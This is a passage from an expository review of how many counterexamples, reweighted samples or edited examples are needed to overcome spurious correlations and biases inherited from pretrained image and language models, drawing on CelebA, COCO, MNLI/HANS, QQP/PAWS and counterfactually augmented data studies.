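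Wang and Russakovsky also picked the best setting after seeing the results. The sweep runs from data in which every positive is a man to data in which every positive is a woman, so for almost any model the FPR difference should pass through zero somewhere in between. A nearly unbiased setting is therefore expected, and the informative results are where it lies and how much AUC is lost there. To find it for a new task, a developer needs a separate validation set with gender labels and has to train a model at each correlation level.

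With 128 fine-tuning images, the correlation had to shift further before the bias fell. At the same share of positives, a set of this size has about 26 people with eye bags, and at a correlation level of 20% only five of them are women. Raising the level by ten points adds fewer than three women, which is probably too few to change a pretrained network much.

Wang and Russakovsky repeated the sweep on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, inferring gender from caption words. They trained on 5,000 images to recognise dining tables, which they made correlate with women, and chairs, which they made correlate with men. The trends were noisier. For chairs at a correlation level of 20%, the MoCo model had an AUC of 0.81 and an FPR difference of −0.015, while the model pretrained on places had a better AUC of 0.84 but a worse FPR difference of −0.024. Fine-tuning the places model at 40% kept its AUC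 at 0.84 and brought the difference to −0.002. This agrees with the result for faces, but the initial gap was only 2.4 percentage points, about a twentieth of the gap for eye bags. With 11 levels to choose from, one could land near zero partly by chance.

### New images or heavier weights

Reweighting removed less of the bias than new images did. At 40%, it cut the FPR difference by 62%, while new images cut it by 89%. The difference is in the number of women with eye bags, since new collection gives the network 84 different women to learn from and reweighting counts the same 42 twice. The total amount of information in the set does not explain the gap, because by the survey formula, reweighting the 1,024 faces from 20% to 40% still leaves an effective size of about 966.

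Other work suggests that repetition is the problem. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) compared three ways of giving a rare class the same influence as a common one during fine-tuning: discarding images of the common class, drawing images of the rare class more often, and multiplying the loss on them. The last two could make worst-group accuracy collapse in long training runs. The paper conjectures that the network overfits the smallest group within the rare class (in CelebA, the blond men) because training repeats each of those images so often or weights it so heavily.

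Discarding images from the larger groups avoids this problem. In their 2020 study, Sagawa and colleagues found that larger networks did worse on reweighted data but better on data balanced by discarding. On CelebA, large networks trained on the balanced data matched or beat the best small networks trained on all the data with reweighting. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which documents a software library for testing such methods, cites a similar 2024 result for pretrained models, in which fine-tuning on a small balanced dataset can give a much more robust model than fine-tuning on a large imbalanced one.

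Balancing by discarding removes many images when counterexamples are rare. To balance the 1,024 faces this way, a developer would have to discard 125 of the 167 men with eye bags, leaving 84 of the original 209 positives. Discarding can also remove the counterexamples themselves. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* reports this for Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which land birds usually appear against land and water birds against water. Shrinking the larger class, land birds, also removed some of the few land birds on water, and worst-group accuracy fell.

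Reweighting can fail for reasons unrelated to pretraining. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) reweighted two language datasets to weaken the correlations between particular words and the labels, then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on them. The evidence of bias became weaker but remained very strong, with p-values of at most 0.000012. Networks trained from scratch on the reweighted data also showed strong evidence of bias, so the data must still have been a source of it. On a third dataset, only the networks trained from scratch showed strong evidence of bias.

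For most developers, new counterexamples are the best option if they can get them. But they need to know which attribute to worry about, and its labels need to be right. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) estimated that 17% of the CelebA faces labelled as wearing earrings have none, and that 8% of those labelled as having none wear them. The earrings attribute had passed Wang and Russakovsky's filter for consistent labels.

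Errors like these do the most damage among counterexamples. Suppose 10 of 1,000 men wear earrings, and annotators wrongly mark 1% of the others as wearing them. About 20 men then have the label, but only about half of them wear earrings. If a developer collects or upweights "men with earrings" from this pool, about half of the photographs added or upweighted will lack the core feature.

### More data with the same skew

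For the CelebA attributes, more fine-tuning data made the choice of pretrained model matter less. Wang and Russakovsky found an exception in a supplementary experiment on COCO. They pretrained one network to recognise gender and another to recognise outdoor parks, using a separate photo collection. To make a more skewed and a less skewed fine-tuning set, they trained a simple model to guess a person's gender from the list of objects in the picture, ranked the pictures by how well the model did, and split the ranking in half. In the skewed half, objects such as handbags or ties would indicate the person's gender.

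On the less skewed half, the choice of pretrained model made little difference. On the more skewed half, the gender-trained model was more biased, and the gap between the two models grew when the fine-tuning set went from 1,000 to 10,000 images. Wang and Russakovsky had not expected the gap to grow. They suggest the data was so skewed that the network kept benefiting from the spurious correlations even with more examples.

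That would explain why both models stayed biased, as Khani and Liang's analysis also predicts for data of unchanged composition, but not why they moved apart. In the linear case, two models that train long enough on data covering every direction end up with the same weights, biased or not. The 10,000 images may have been enough to build a gender shortcut out of features that the gender-trained model already had, but not enough for the other model to catch up. Whatever the cause, a developer can't rely on the amount of new data to remove a pretrained bias when that data is strongly skewed in the same direction.

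The researchers also varied salience by blurring either the objects or the people. Blurring the objects made gender the easier feature to learn, and the two models differed more than when the people were blurred. Here the gap did shrink with more data.

### Appearances that pretraining left out

A pretrained model can also be biased because its pretraining data left out one version of an object. Wang and Russakovsky give the example of soap, which can be a bar or come in a pump bottle. A model pretrained only on pump bottles may do worse on bars even after fine-tuning on both. In this case, the quantity to adjust is the share of positive examples that show the missing version, since no spurious feature is linked to the wrong label.

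To study this with faces, they combined pairs of CelebA attributes into single labels, such as "light hair" for blond or brown hair. For each of 12 pairs, they pretrained one network on only the first attribute and another on only the second. They then fine-tuned both on the combined label and compared their AUC on the second attribute. With 128 images, half of the positives from each attribute, the network pretrained on the first attribute scored 0.124 (±0.023) lower. With 1,024 images, the gap was 0.036 (±0.007).

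They then started from a fine-tuning set in which only 10% of the positives had the second attribute, and raised this share until the disadvantaged network matched the other one. Raising it to 30% was enough for six of the 12 pairs with 128 images and for eight of the 12 with 1,024. For the remaining pairs, tripling the share didn't make up for the absence of such positives from pretraining. The abstract's phrase "relatively minor interventions" fits the typical pair better than the difficult ones.

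They also tried a more realistic case, using photographs from Dollar Street and COCO. Dollar Street shows household objects from homes across the world, including many poor ones, whereas COCO's pictures come mostly from richer regions. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned networks on 128 images of 15 kinds of object, 90% from COCO and 10% from Dollar Street, and tested them on Dollar Street. They counted an answer as correct if the object was among the network's five best guesses. A network pretrained on ImageNet had an accuracy of 8.4%, and one pretrained on GeoDE, a dataset built to be geographically diverse, reached 13.1%. When they raised the Dollar Street share to 20%, the ImageNet network reached 21.7%.

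In absolute terms, this means going from 13 Dollar Street photographs to 26. There are 15 kinds of object, so at least two had no Dollar Street photograph in the smaller set. It is therefore not surprising that 13 more made such a difference, and the same step would probably achieve less in a larger set. The comparison also gives the extra photographs only to the ImageNet network, though they would presumably have helped the GeoDE network too. The result shows that 13 well-chosen photographs helped more than a better pretrained model, but it does not show how much the better model would have added if both had been used.

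Some differences in performance between groups persist whatever the composition of the training data. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-based classifiers to tell malignant from benign skin lesions on sets with controlled mixes of sex and age, then tested them on balanced data. Differences between men and women mostly followed the mix. Two training methods designed to reduce such differences worked on balanced and mostly female data but did little on mostly male data. But the classifiers did best on younger patients with every age mix, including those in which most of the training images came from older patients.

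Raumanns and colleagues did not compare pretrained models, so they can't say whether any of this was inherited. But the age result is a reason for caution about shifting the data until the model performs equally well on each group. If lesions on older skin are harder to classify, no share of older patients in the fine-tuning data will close the gap, and a developer who keeps adding them may blame the pretrained model for a difficulty in the images.

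### Other networks and larger datasets

Wang and Russakovsky used one architecture throughout. They expected the results to carry over to others because Salman and colleagues had seen similar behaviour across several architectures. They also fine-tuned every layer, which gives the new data the best chance of overwriting the pretrained bias, and they suspect that frozen layers explain why Salman and colleagues found more persistent bias. For each face task, the training and test images came from the same collection, so the counterexamples in training looked much like the test cases.

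Work from 2025 and 2026 has tested parts of the result on other models. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet with classifiers trained from scratch on seven datasets. Pretraining raised accuracy, most of all on small datasets, but had no consistent effect on the gaps between groups. Wang and Russakovsky had found that the network trained from scratch was less biased when data was scarce. The two findings are compatible because the smallest of the seven datasets has about 10,000 images, more than twice the number at which the eye-bag models converged.

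The same benchmark shows that the training procedure can also change the measured gaps. Wang and Russakovsky used stochastic gradient descent as the optimizer throughout. When Tan and colleagues replaced it with Adam, a common alternative, the accuracy gap between men and women on a CelebA hair task grew from 6.8 to 7.9 percentage points. On a different set of faces, the gap between racial groups shrank from 3.3 to 2.3 points. These changes are small compared with the shift from −0.46 to −0.05 for eye bags, but about as large as the differences in the COCO chair experiment.

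Ramos and colleagues argue that systems built on CLIP converge because later training pulls every version of CLIP towards the representation that a frozen language model requires, which leaves little room for differences in pretrained bias to show. They measured how closely ten versions agreed on which pairs of images were similar, and the average agreement rose from 0.940 before this training to 0.994 after it. The result supports the view that enough shared training makes the starting point irrelevant. However, agreement was already high before the later training, and two models can agree on nearly all image pairs while differing on the few that matter for a particular bias.

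Other results suggest that pretraining keeps some influence after fine-tuning. *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* reports that networks pretrained on large labelled datasets such as ImageNet-21k are more likely to retain their biases than networks pretrained without labels, regardless of the fine-tuning dataset. If so, MoCo, which was pretrained without labels, may have been one of the easier models to correct, even though it was initially the most biased on eye bags. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) studied the tendency of vision transformers to rely on where in the picture something appears. It found signs that fine-tuned transformers inherit some of this bias from ImageNet pretraining. However, transformers trained from scratch had slightly more of it, so pretraining was still the better choice.

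None of these studies tests a deliberately biased pretrained model across a range of correlation levels, so none measures how many extra points of shift an inherited bias requires. Among studies of larger models, *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) comes closest to such a sweep. It fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, which answers questions about images, on different mixtures of pictures with and without a misleading cue. Training only on pictures with the cue raised accuracy on new pictures of that kind from 39% to 79%, but accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 73% to 57%. A mixture reached 69% on the misleading pictures and 65% on the ordinary ones. That was still a loss of 8.7 points on ordinary pictures, larger than the 0.03 in AUC that the eye-bag classifier lost in a similar correction.

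## How many counterexamples does a pretrained language model need?

The image experiments measured how far a dataset's makeup had to shift before a classifier's bias fell. Language researchers have more often counted individual counterexamples, starting with data that has none and adding a few at a time.

Pretraining leaves a language model able to detect many properties of a sentence, from the presence of the word "the" to the form of the main verb, but more likely to use some than others. If the fine-tuning data fits two properties equally well, the model's answers on new sentences show which one it prefers. The number of counterexamples needed to overturn this preference measures its strength. Unlike the gender bias that Wang and Russakovsky planted, these preferences were not introduced deliberately, so the counts may partly reflect the network's architecture.

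### Ten sentences in ten thousand

*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) pairs four grammatical features with five surface features to create 20 ambiguous tasks. In one task, the core feature is a main verb ending in "-ing" and the spurious feature is the word "the". Every sentence in the ambiguous training data has both features or neither. A counterexample has only one of them, and its label follows the core feature. Each training set had 10,000 sentences, of which 0, 10, 30 or 100 (0%, 0.1%, 0.3% or 1%) were counterexamples.

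They pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and added the published RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They tested each fine-tuned model on sentences where the two features disagree, built from different templates so that memorised sentence patterns wouldn't help. A score of 1 means the model always follows the grammar, and −1 means it always follows the surface feature.

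Without counterexamples, only RoBERTa-base often followed the grammar, and it still followed the surface feature much of the time. The models pretrained on 1 billion words needed between 10 and 30 counterexamples to switch to the grammar. Those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words needed between 30 and 100. The models pretrained on 1 million words never completed the switch.

These thresholds reflect more than how much grammar each model knows, because a model can detect a grammatical feature long before it prefers to use it. When Warstadt and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on unambiguous data, nearly all of them learned nearly every feature. The exceptions were two grammatical features that models with less than 100 million words of pretraining handled poorly, and the researchers excluded those cases. The comparison between models is imperfect because the researchers also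 considered smaller networks to avoid overfitting on the smaller pretraining sets, and RoBERTa-base learned from a wider range of text.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. In one task, the core feature is an irregular past-tense verb and the spurious feature is title-style capitalisation. RoBERTa-base needed only 10 counterexamples to rely on the verb. Over five passes through the data, those ten sentences accounted for 50 of the 50,000 it processed. Models pretrained on 100 million or 1 billion words needed 100 counterexamples. The 1-million-word models eventually stopped relying on capitalisation but never learned to use the verb, so counterexamples can remove one association without establishing the right one.

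Most models ignored sentence length even without counterexamples, but they relied heavily on capitalisation. RoBERTa-base usually relied on grammar rather than the presence of "the", even when "the" predicted every training label. The tasks are still used to test what pretraining teaches. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) describes them as one of the hidden evaluations in a competition to pretrain models on small amounts of text.

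### Extractability

Extractability, which is how easily a feature can be read out of a pretrained model's representations, could explain why capitalisation would be harder to overturn than sentence length. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed this explanation in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, predicting that a model would need fewer counterexamples when the core feature was easy to extract compared with the spurious one.

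To measure extractability they used minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's labels to someone who already has the sentences. The sender splits the data into blocks of growing size, trains a classifier on the blocks already sent, and uses its predictions to encode the next block:

$$\text{MDL} = \sum_{k}\ \sum_{i \in \text{block } k} -\log_2 p_{k-1}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

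Here $p_{k-1}$ is the probability that the classifier trained on the earlier blocks gives to the correct label. For the first block there is no trained classifier, so each label takes one bit to encode. After that, a label takes one bit if the classifier is guessing, less than 0.02 bits if it gives the correct label a probability of 99%, and 6.6 bits if it gives it 1%. An easy feature has a low total because the classifier soon predicts it well. Relative extractability is the MDL of the spurious feature divided by that of the core feature, so a ratio above 1 means the core feature is easier to extract.

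Lovering and colleagues divided examples into four groups: those with both features, those with neither, those with only the spurious feature and those with only the core feature. The training data began with equal numbers of examples with both features and examples with neither. They then replaced 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the data with examples that had only the spurious feature, labelled negative. Examples with only the core feature never appeared in training.

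They first tried this on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers, using a small recurrent network with no pretraining. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2. When the core feature was the presence of the number 1, the ratio was about 1.3, and the network made no errors once 0.1% of the data, or 200 sequences, were counterexamples. When the core feature was that the first and last numbers matched, the ratio was about 0.001, and the network failed even when a large share of the data were counterexamples. Transmitting this core feature took about 398,000 bits, twice as many as guessing would take, because classifiers trained on the small early blocks overfitted and made confident mistakes.

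In their experiments with pretrained models, Lovering and colleagues used 2,000 template-generated sentences per task, and the models classified each sentence as grammatical or not. They built 20 pairs of features. In one pair, the core feature was agreement between subject and verb, and the spurious feature was a singular noun just before the verb. For each pair they recorded the lowest counterexample rate at which a model's F-score, which combines precision and recall, exceeded 0.99 on a test set that included counterexamples.

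T5, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 eventually learned all 20 pairs. An older kind of model, a recurrent network built on GloVe word vectors, learned 11. The table gives rank correlations between relative extractability and two outcomes, the lowest sufficient rate and the average F-score across all rates. The average F-scores come from a later summary by Lovering and colleagues.

| Model | Correlation with lowest sufficient rate | Correlation with average F-score | Pairs learned |
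|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | 0.79 | 20 of 20 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | 0.83 | 20 of 20 |
| T5 | −0.67 | 0.57 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | 0.73 | 20 of 20 |
| GloVe | −0.58 | 0.14 | 11 of 20 |

The prediction held for the four pretrained transformers on both measures. For GloVe, whether it held depended on the measure, and most tasks needed a 50% counterexample rate no matter how easy the core feature was to extract. When the core feature was the easier one to extract, the transformers often used it without any counterexamples. T5 generally needed more counterexamples than the others, possibly because the researchers gave it a classification layer instead of having it answer in text as it did in pretraining.

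Lovering and colleagues note that they have not shown that extractability is the cause. The correlation is also less surprising than it may look. For the sentence tasks, they estimated the core feature's extractability by training a network to tell "both" examples from counterexamples, and fine-tuning has to teach much the same distinction. Because this estimate requires counterexamples, a developer who wanted to use it to predict how many to collect would already need a fair number of them.

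### The same test with reinforcement learning

Chatbot developers also fine-tune with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces text and learns to produce more of what earns a high reward. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) repeated Lovering's design with GPT-2 and 24,576 prompts taken from film reviews. The reward favoured a positive continuation if the prompt had the core feature and a negative one if it didn't.

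The share of counterexamples GPT-2 needed also depended on extractability. When the core feature was easier to extract than the spurious one, GPT-2 earned a high reward on counterexamples whatever their share in training. In one task, prompts opened with a phrase like "A film review", where the core feature was the word "film" (as opposed to "movie") and the spurious feature was the opening "A". The extractability ratio was 0.65, and 1% counterexamples were enough. When the core feature was a high rating out of ten, the ratio was 0.57 and the model needed 5%. When it was an even number of spaces near the start of the prompt, the ratio was 0.19 and the model needed 50%.

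At the 50% rate, GPT-2's reward on prompts with both features fell sharply, and Cruz and colleagues suggest that it had learned to write negative text every time. This strategy scores perfectly on the counterexamples, which all call for negative text, so the 50% result probably doesn't mean that GPT-2 learned to count spaces. On prompts with only the core feature, more counterexamples clearly helped in just one task. The researchers also discarded runs that scored badly on prompts with neither feature, so the results describe only fine-tuning that had gone reasonably well.

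### Counterexamples already in the data

Large public datasets contain some counterexamples by accident. MNLI is a set of 393,000 sentence pairs, labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second. Pairs that share most of their words usually have the label "implies", so a model can do well by measuring word overlap. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) exposed this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* with HANS, a test set where overlap is misleading. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" doesn't imply "The manager saw the tourists". Models trained on MNLI plus HANS-like examples mostly did very well on HANS, which led McCoy and colleagues to ask how many counterexamples a model needs.

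In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found that MNLI contains 727 pairs, about 0.2% of the data, in which every word of the second sentence occurs in the first, yet the first doesn't imply the second. After fine-tuning on MNLI, BERT-base scored 62.5% on HANS, where guessing gives 50%, and RoBERTa-large scored 77.1%. A BERT trained on the same data without pretraining scored 49.9%, so the counterexamples didn't help it.

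To check that the counterexamples were responsible, Tu and colleagues removed the non-implying pairs from MNLI, starting with those with the highest overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell steadily, and for most pretrained models it was close to chance once 6.4% of the training data was gone. Removing the same number of random pairs did not lower accuracy. But 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, so most of those removed had less than complete overlap. The models were evidently learning from these partial counterexamples too, so MNLI contains more than 727 helpful examples.

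The 727 pairs also did not cover everything that HANS tests. About 85% of them match only one of its three categories, in which the second sentence reuses words from the first in any order. RoBERTa-base scored 88.5% on that category, but 70.0% where the second sentence copies a whole clause and 63.9% where it copies an unbroken run of words.

Results were much worse on QQP, a paraphrase-detection dataset of 364,000 question pairs. In 247 of these pairs, or 0.07%, the two questions contain the same words but differ in meaning. PAWS, a test set of such pairs, includes "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" alongside the same question with "smart" and "dumb" swapped. The pretrained models scored between 36.1% and 42.6% on PAWS, and the BERT trained from scratch scored 40.6%.

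Tu and colleagues suggest that PAWS takes more examples to learn. When they trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each test set, accuracy on HANS quickly reached 100%, while accuracy on PAWS rose slowly to about 90%. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 for HANS, and have more complex grammar.

Fine-tuning BERT-base on QQP together with MNLI and other datasets for related tasks raised its PAWS score from 36.1% to 45.9%, but most of this gain depended on a few counterexamples in QQP. Removing 228 counterexamples, 0.06% of QQP, cut the score to 38.2%, whereas removing 228 random pairs left it at 44.3%.

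Longer fine-tuning also helped. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI and QQP pairs levelled off after about three passes through the data, but accuracy on HANS and PAWS kept rising until about the tenth, so a developer who stops when ordinary accuracy levels off will miss some of the improvement. BERT-base scored 53.8% on HANS in McCoy and colleagues' work and 62.5% when Tu and colleagues fine-tuned it for up to 20 passes. The loss on high-overlap counterexamples took more than 15 passes to approach zero, much as rare counterexamples took effect slowly in the two-weight example.

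Tu and colleagues leave open why the extra passes didn't lead BERT to memorise the counterexamples. The face classifier that Sagawa and colleagues trained in 2019 appears to have memorised its counterexamples.

### Why there is no single threshold

The table lists the counterexample counts. For the natural datasets, these are the numbers present in the data, because Tu and colleagues did not look for a switching point.

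| Source and model | Training examples | Counterexamples | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warstadt and colleagues: RoBERTa, 1 million words of pretraining | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | Switch not completed |
| RoBERTa, 10 million or 100 million words | 10,000 | 30 to 100 | 0.3% to 1% | Switches to grammar |
| RoBERTa, 1 billion words | 10,000 | 10 to 30 | 0.1% to 0.3% | Switches to grammar |
| RoBERTa-base, about 30 billion words | 10,000 | 0 | 0% | Part of the way |
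| RoBERTa-base, irregular verb against capitalisation | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | Follows the verb |
| Lovering and colleagues: recurrent network, easy core feature | 200,000 | 200 | 0.1% | No errors |
| T5, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, 20 feature pairs | 2,000 | 0 to 1,000 | 0% to 50% | F-score above 0.99; rate depends on the pair |
| Cruz and colleagues: GPT-2, three harder core features | 24,576 | 246; 1,229; 12,288 | 1%; 5%; 50% | High reward on counterexamples |
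| Tu and colleagues: pretrained models on MNLI | 393,000 | 727 | 0.2% | 62.5% to 77.1% on HANS |
| Pretrained models on QQP | 364,000 | 247 | 0.07% | 36.1% to 42.6% on PAWS |

These experiments can't show whether the number of counterexamples or their share of the dataset matters more, because none of them varied the number and the dataset size separately. That makes it hard to conclude that 0.1% to 1% is usually enough, since 0.1% means two sentences in Lovering's language tasks, ten in Warstadt's and 393 in a dataset the size of MNLI. The share also depends on which examples are counted in the total. The 727 pairs are 0.2% of MNLI, but Lovering and colleagues, citing McCoy's work, put the exceptions at 10% of the training examples with lexical overlap.

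The counterexamples also differ in kind. Some of Warstadt's have the grammatical feature without the surface feature and others have the reverse, so replacing half of the data with them would bring the correlation between the spurious feature and the label to zero. Lovering's all pair the spurious feature with a negative label. If they make up a share $p$ of the data, the correlation is $(1-p)/(1+p)$, which is still 0.33 at a rate of 50% and never becomes negative.

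Even so, a small share of counterexamples can be enough on these artificial tasks. With 1% counterexamples in Warstadt's data, most of the models had switched to the grammatical feature, even though the correlation between the surface feature and the label was still 0.98. The eye-bag classifier needed a much larger change, from a correlation level of 20% to 40%, to lose most of its bias. This is probably mainly because grammar determines the label perfectly in the language tasks, whereas eye bags in a photograph are a noisy core feature. The two-weight classifier also needed balanced data when its core feature was noisy.

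### Larger models

The models in the table date from 2020 or earlier, and BERT-base has only 110 million parameters. Studies of models with 2 billion to 70 billion parameters have mostly compared a few datasets of fixed composition, so they provide no comparable switching points.

In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 200 arithmetic examples with no counterexamples. Each example gave two numbers, and the answer equaled both the first plus 2 and the second minus 2. On new examples where these two rules disagreed, the model followed the first rule 65.3% of the time and the second 34.7%. The first number was in Chinese numerals and the second in English words, so the model could have favored the first rule because of the number's position or its script.

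Gao and colleagues settled the ambiguity without counterexamples by stating the intended rule in words, but only when they built the statement into the training objective. When they just put it before each training example, accuracy was between 36.8% and 56.3%. When they also trained the model to make the correct answer less likely after a misleading statement, accuracy rose to between 96.3% and 100%, even though the test questions included no statement.

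A second experiment shows that a large share of counterexamples may not be enough. The same model learned to choose among five diagnoses from a description of a patient. Some descriptions included a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in 30% of those training cases. At test time, accuracy was 65.8% without a suggestion and 37.0% with a misleading one. Relying on the suggestion was reasonable given the data, because the core feature, the patient's symptoms, is far from perfect here. Always accepting the suggestion would have been right in 70% of the training cases that included one, more often than the fine-tuned model was from the symptoms alone.

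*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal et al., 2025) compared Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters after training on data in which 10% or 90% of the examples had a spurious pattern. The 90% share badly hurt performance on some question-answering tasks but barely affected arithmetic, where accuracy sometimes rose. Larger models may have been more robust, though the researchers call this inconclusive. The remaining examples lacked the pattern but didn't necessarily contradict it, so they can't be assumed to be counterexamples.

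In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues come closer to overwriting an existing bias. They worked with four reward models, which score answers so that developers can train chatbots on the scores. The models had 2 billion to 27 billion parameters and already favoured answers with superficial features such as jargon or vagueness. For each of five features, the researchers fine-tuned the models on a mix of ordinary comparisons and added ones in which a good answer beat a worse answer that had been rewritten to have the feature.

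The average gap between how often the models and human judges favoured the rewritten answers fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The share of individual comparisons on which the models disagreed with the human majority fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%. This disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models had favoured lists about as often as people did, and flattery less often, so they had no excess preference for the counterexamples to correct.

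## Which counterexamples work best?

A developer can get counterexamples in several ways. In the set of 1,000 faces with a correlation level of 80%, discarding images until the four groups are equal leaves 400 faces. Adding photographs instead takes 300 new blond men and 300 new non-blond women, for a total of 1,600 faces. Adding only the blond men isn't enough, because 80% of the women would still be blond, compared with 50% of the men. The developer can also edit the existing photographs without adding new ones, by copying every face, changing the hair in the copy from blond to non-blond or the reverse, and flipping the label.

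Each face and its copy show the same gender but have opposite labels, so gender can't predict the label in the combined set of 2,000, however skewed the originals were. The same is true of age, hairstyle and anything else the edit doesn't change, including unlabelled attributes. Balancing the group sizes guarantees this only for gender. The edited copies alone have a correlation level of 20%, so a developer can also use them as a fully reversed dataset.

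### Sixty-four faces

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used edited pairs to test how small a corrective dataset could be. Each set had 32 CelebA photographs of women and 32 edited copies. They changed the hair with InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits images from written instructions. The model often altered skin tone and eye colour too, so they kept only the changes inside the hair region.

They then fine-tuned CLIP on 64 such images. Its worst-group accuracy was well above the trend for networks trained from scratch on CelebA, and its overall accuracy was high. When they fine-tuned the same CLIP model on all of CelebA, where 24% of women but only 2% of men are blond, its worst-group accuracy was barely above the trend. Networks trained from scratch on edited faces were also robust, but much less accurate, even when they were trained on many more faces. The paper gives these results only as graphs.

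Editing may not have been essential. In an appendix, Cohen-Wang and colleagues report fine-tuning CLIP on 64 unedited photographs of women, half blond and half non-blond, and they describe that model as accurate and robust too. In the main text, they call editing more effective than balancing but don't say by how much. In theory, editing should help most when the set is small, because the two photographs in an edited pair have the same irrelevant attributes, while separate groups of women differ by chance. If half of all women have some irrelevant attribute, the difference in its frequency between 32 blond women and 32 non-blond women has a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points.

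Neither set included any men, so CLIP had to extend what it learned from women. The two-feature classifier shows when this can work. In this example, pretraining leaves a weight of 0.2 on hair and 0.8 on gender, and the classifier also has a constant term that starts at zero. Every training face has $s = 1$, so gradient descent always changes the gender weight and the constant by the same amount. Training ends with a hair weight of 1, a gender weight of 0.4 and a constant of −0.4. For women, the gender term and the constant cancel, but a blond man scores 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the classifier labels him correctly by a small margin. If the gender weight had started above 1, the classifier would have mislabeled him, and no test on women would have revealed the problem. In the experiment, relative to accuracy on women, CLIP did better on men than networks trained from scratch did.

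CLIP's pretraining may explain even more of the result. Cohen-Wang and colleagues started from a version that could already classify hair colour and fine-tuned it for 16 passes over the data. All 64 images fit into one batch, so the model was updated in just 16 small steps. The same researchers had found that brief fine-tuning preserves much of such a model's robustness. They don't compare the result with CLIP before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much it learned from the 64 faces.

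The less robust model in this comparison probably got most of its bias from CelebA. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a tiny, clean dataset can replace a large, biased one, but weak evidence about overwriting a bias from pretraining.

### Rewritten reviews

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to make similar edits to text. The workers made negative film reviews positive and positive ones negative, changing only what was necessary. In the original reviews, "romantic" predicted a positive label and "horror" a negative one. Workers had no reason to change such words, so when the original and edited reviews were combined, the words appeared under both labels and no longer helped a linear classifier.

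The table shows the accuracy of a linear classifier and of BERT on original and rewritten test reviews.

| Training reviews | Linear: originals | Linear: rewrites | BERT: originals | BERT: rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 rewrites | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both (3,400) | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

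Training only on rewrites reverses the correlations, and the linear classifier overcorrected so badly that it lost much more accuracy on the originals than BERT did. BERT may have lost less because its pretraining text had already weakened these associations. Training on a mixture of originals and rewrites lowered each model's accuracy on ordinary reviews by less than two percentage points compared with training on the same number of originals.

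The same pool of workers wrote the training and test rewrites, which makes the test easy. But BERT also improved on text from other sources, from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews and from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts.

Results were less favourable on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs with the labels "implies", "contradicts" and "neither". Fine-tuning BERT on 8,300 pairs, most of them edited, gave 67.1% accuracy on edited test pairs, slightly better than the 64.3% from 500,000 ordinary pairs. But on ordinary test pairs, the small set gave 73.5% and the large one 90.4%. Editing each review also cost 65 cents and took about five minutes.

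### When edits change too little

Hair colour is nearly a single core feature, so an edit can change all of it. But the meaning of a sentence depends on verbs, numbers, negation and much else, and an editor usually changes only one of these. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) proves for a linear model that such partial edits can be worse than none.

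Suppose there are three core features and one spurious feature, each equal to the label plus independent noise with variance 1. Without edits, least squares gives all four the same weight. Now suppose editors add a copy of each example in which they flip the label and only one core feature. The other two core features, like the spurious feature, then point to the right label in the original and the wrong one in the copy, so the classifier gives all three zero weight.

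| Training data | Accuracy when the spurious feature is random | Accuracy when it always misleads |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | 91% | 84% |
| Edits to one core feature | 84% | 84% |
| Edits to all three core features | 96% | 96% |

The partial edits remove the bias, but they also remove so much useful information that the classifier performs no better, even where the spurious feature is always misleading.

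Joshi and He saw the same problem when they fine-tuned RoBERTa on 1,400 SNLI examples. When all the training edits inserted words, the model scored 79.3% on test edits of that kind but 55.0% on edits that changed a negation, compared with 69.3% on the negation edits after training on ordinary examples. Using more kinds of edit improved accuracy on MNLI, even with the total number of examples fixed.

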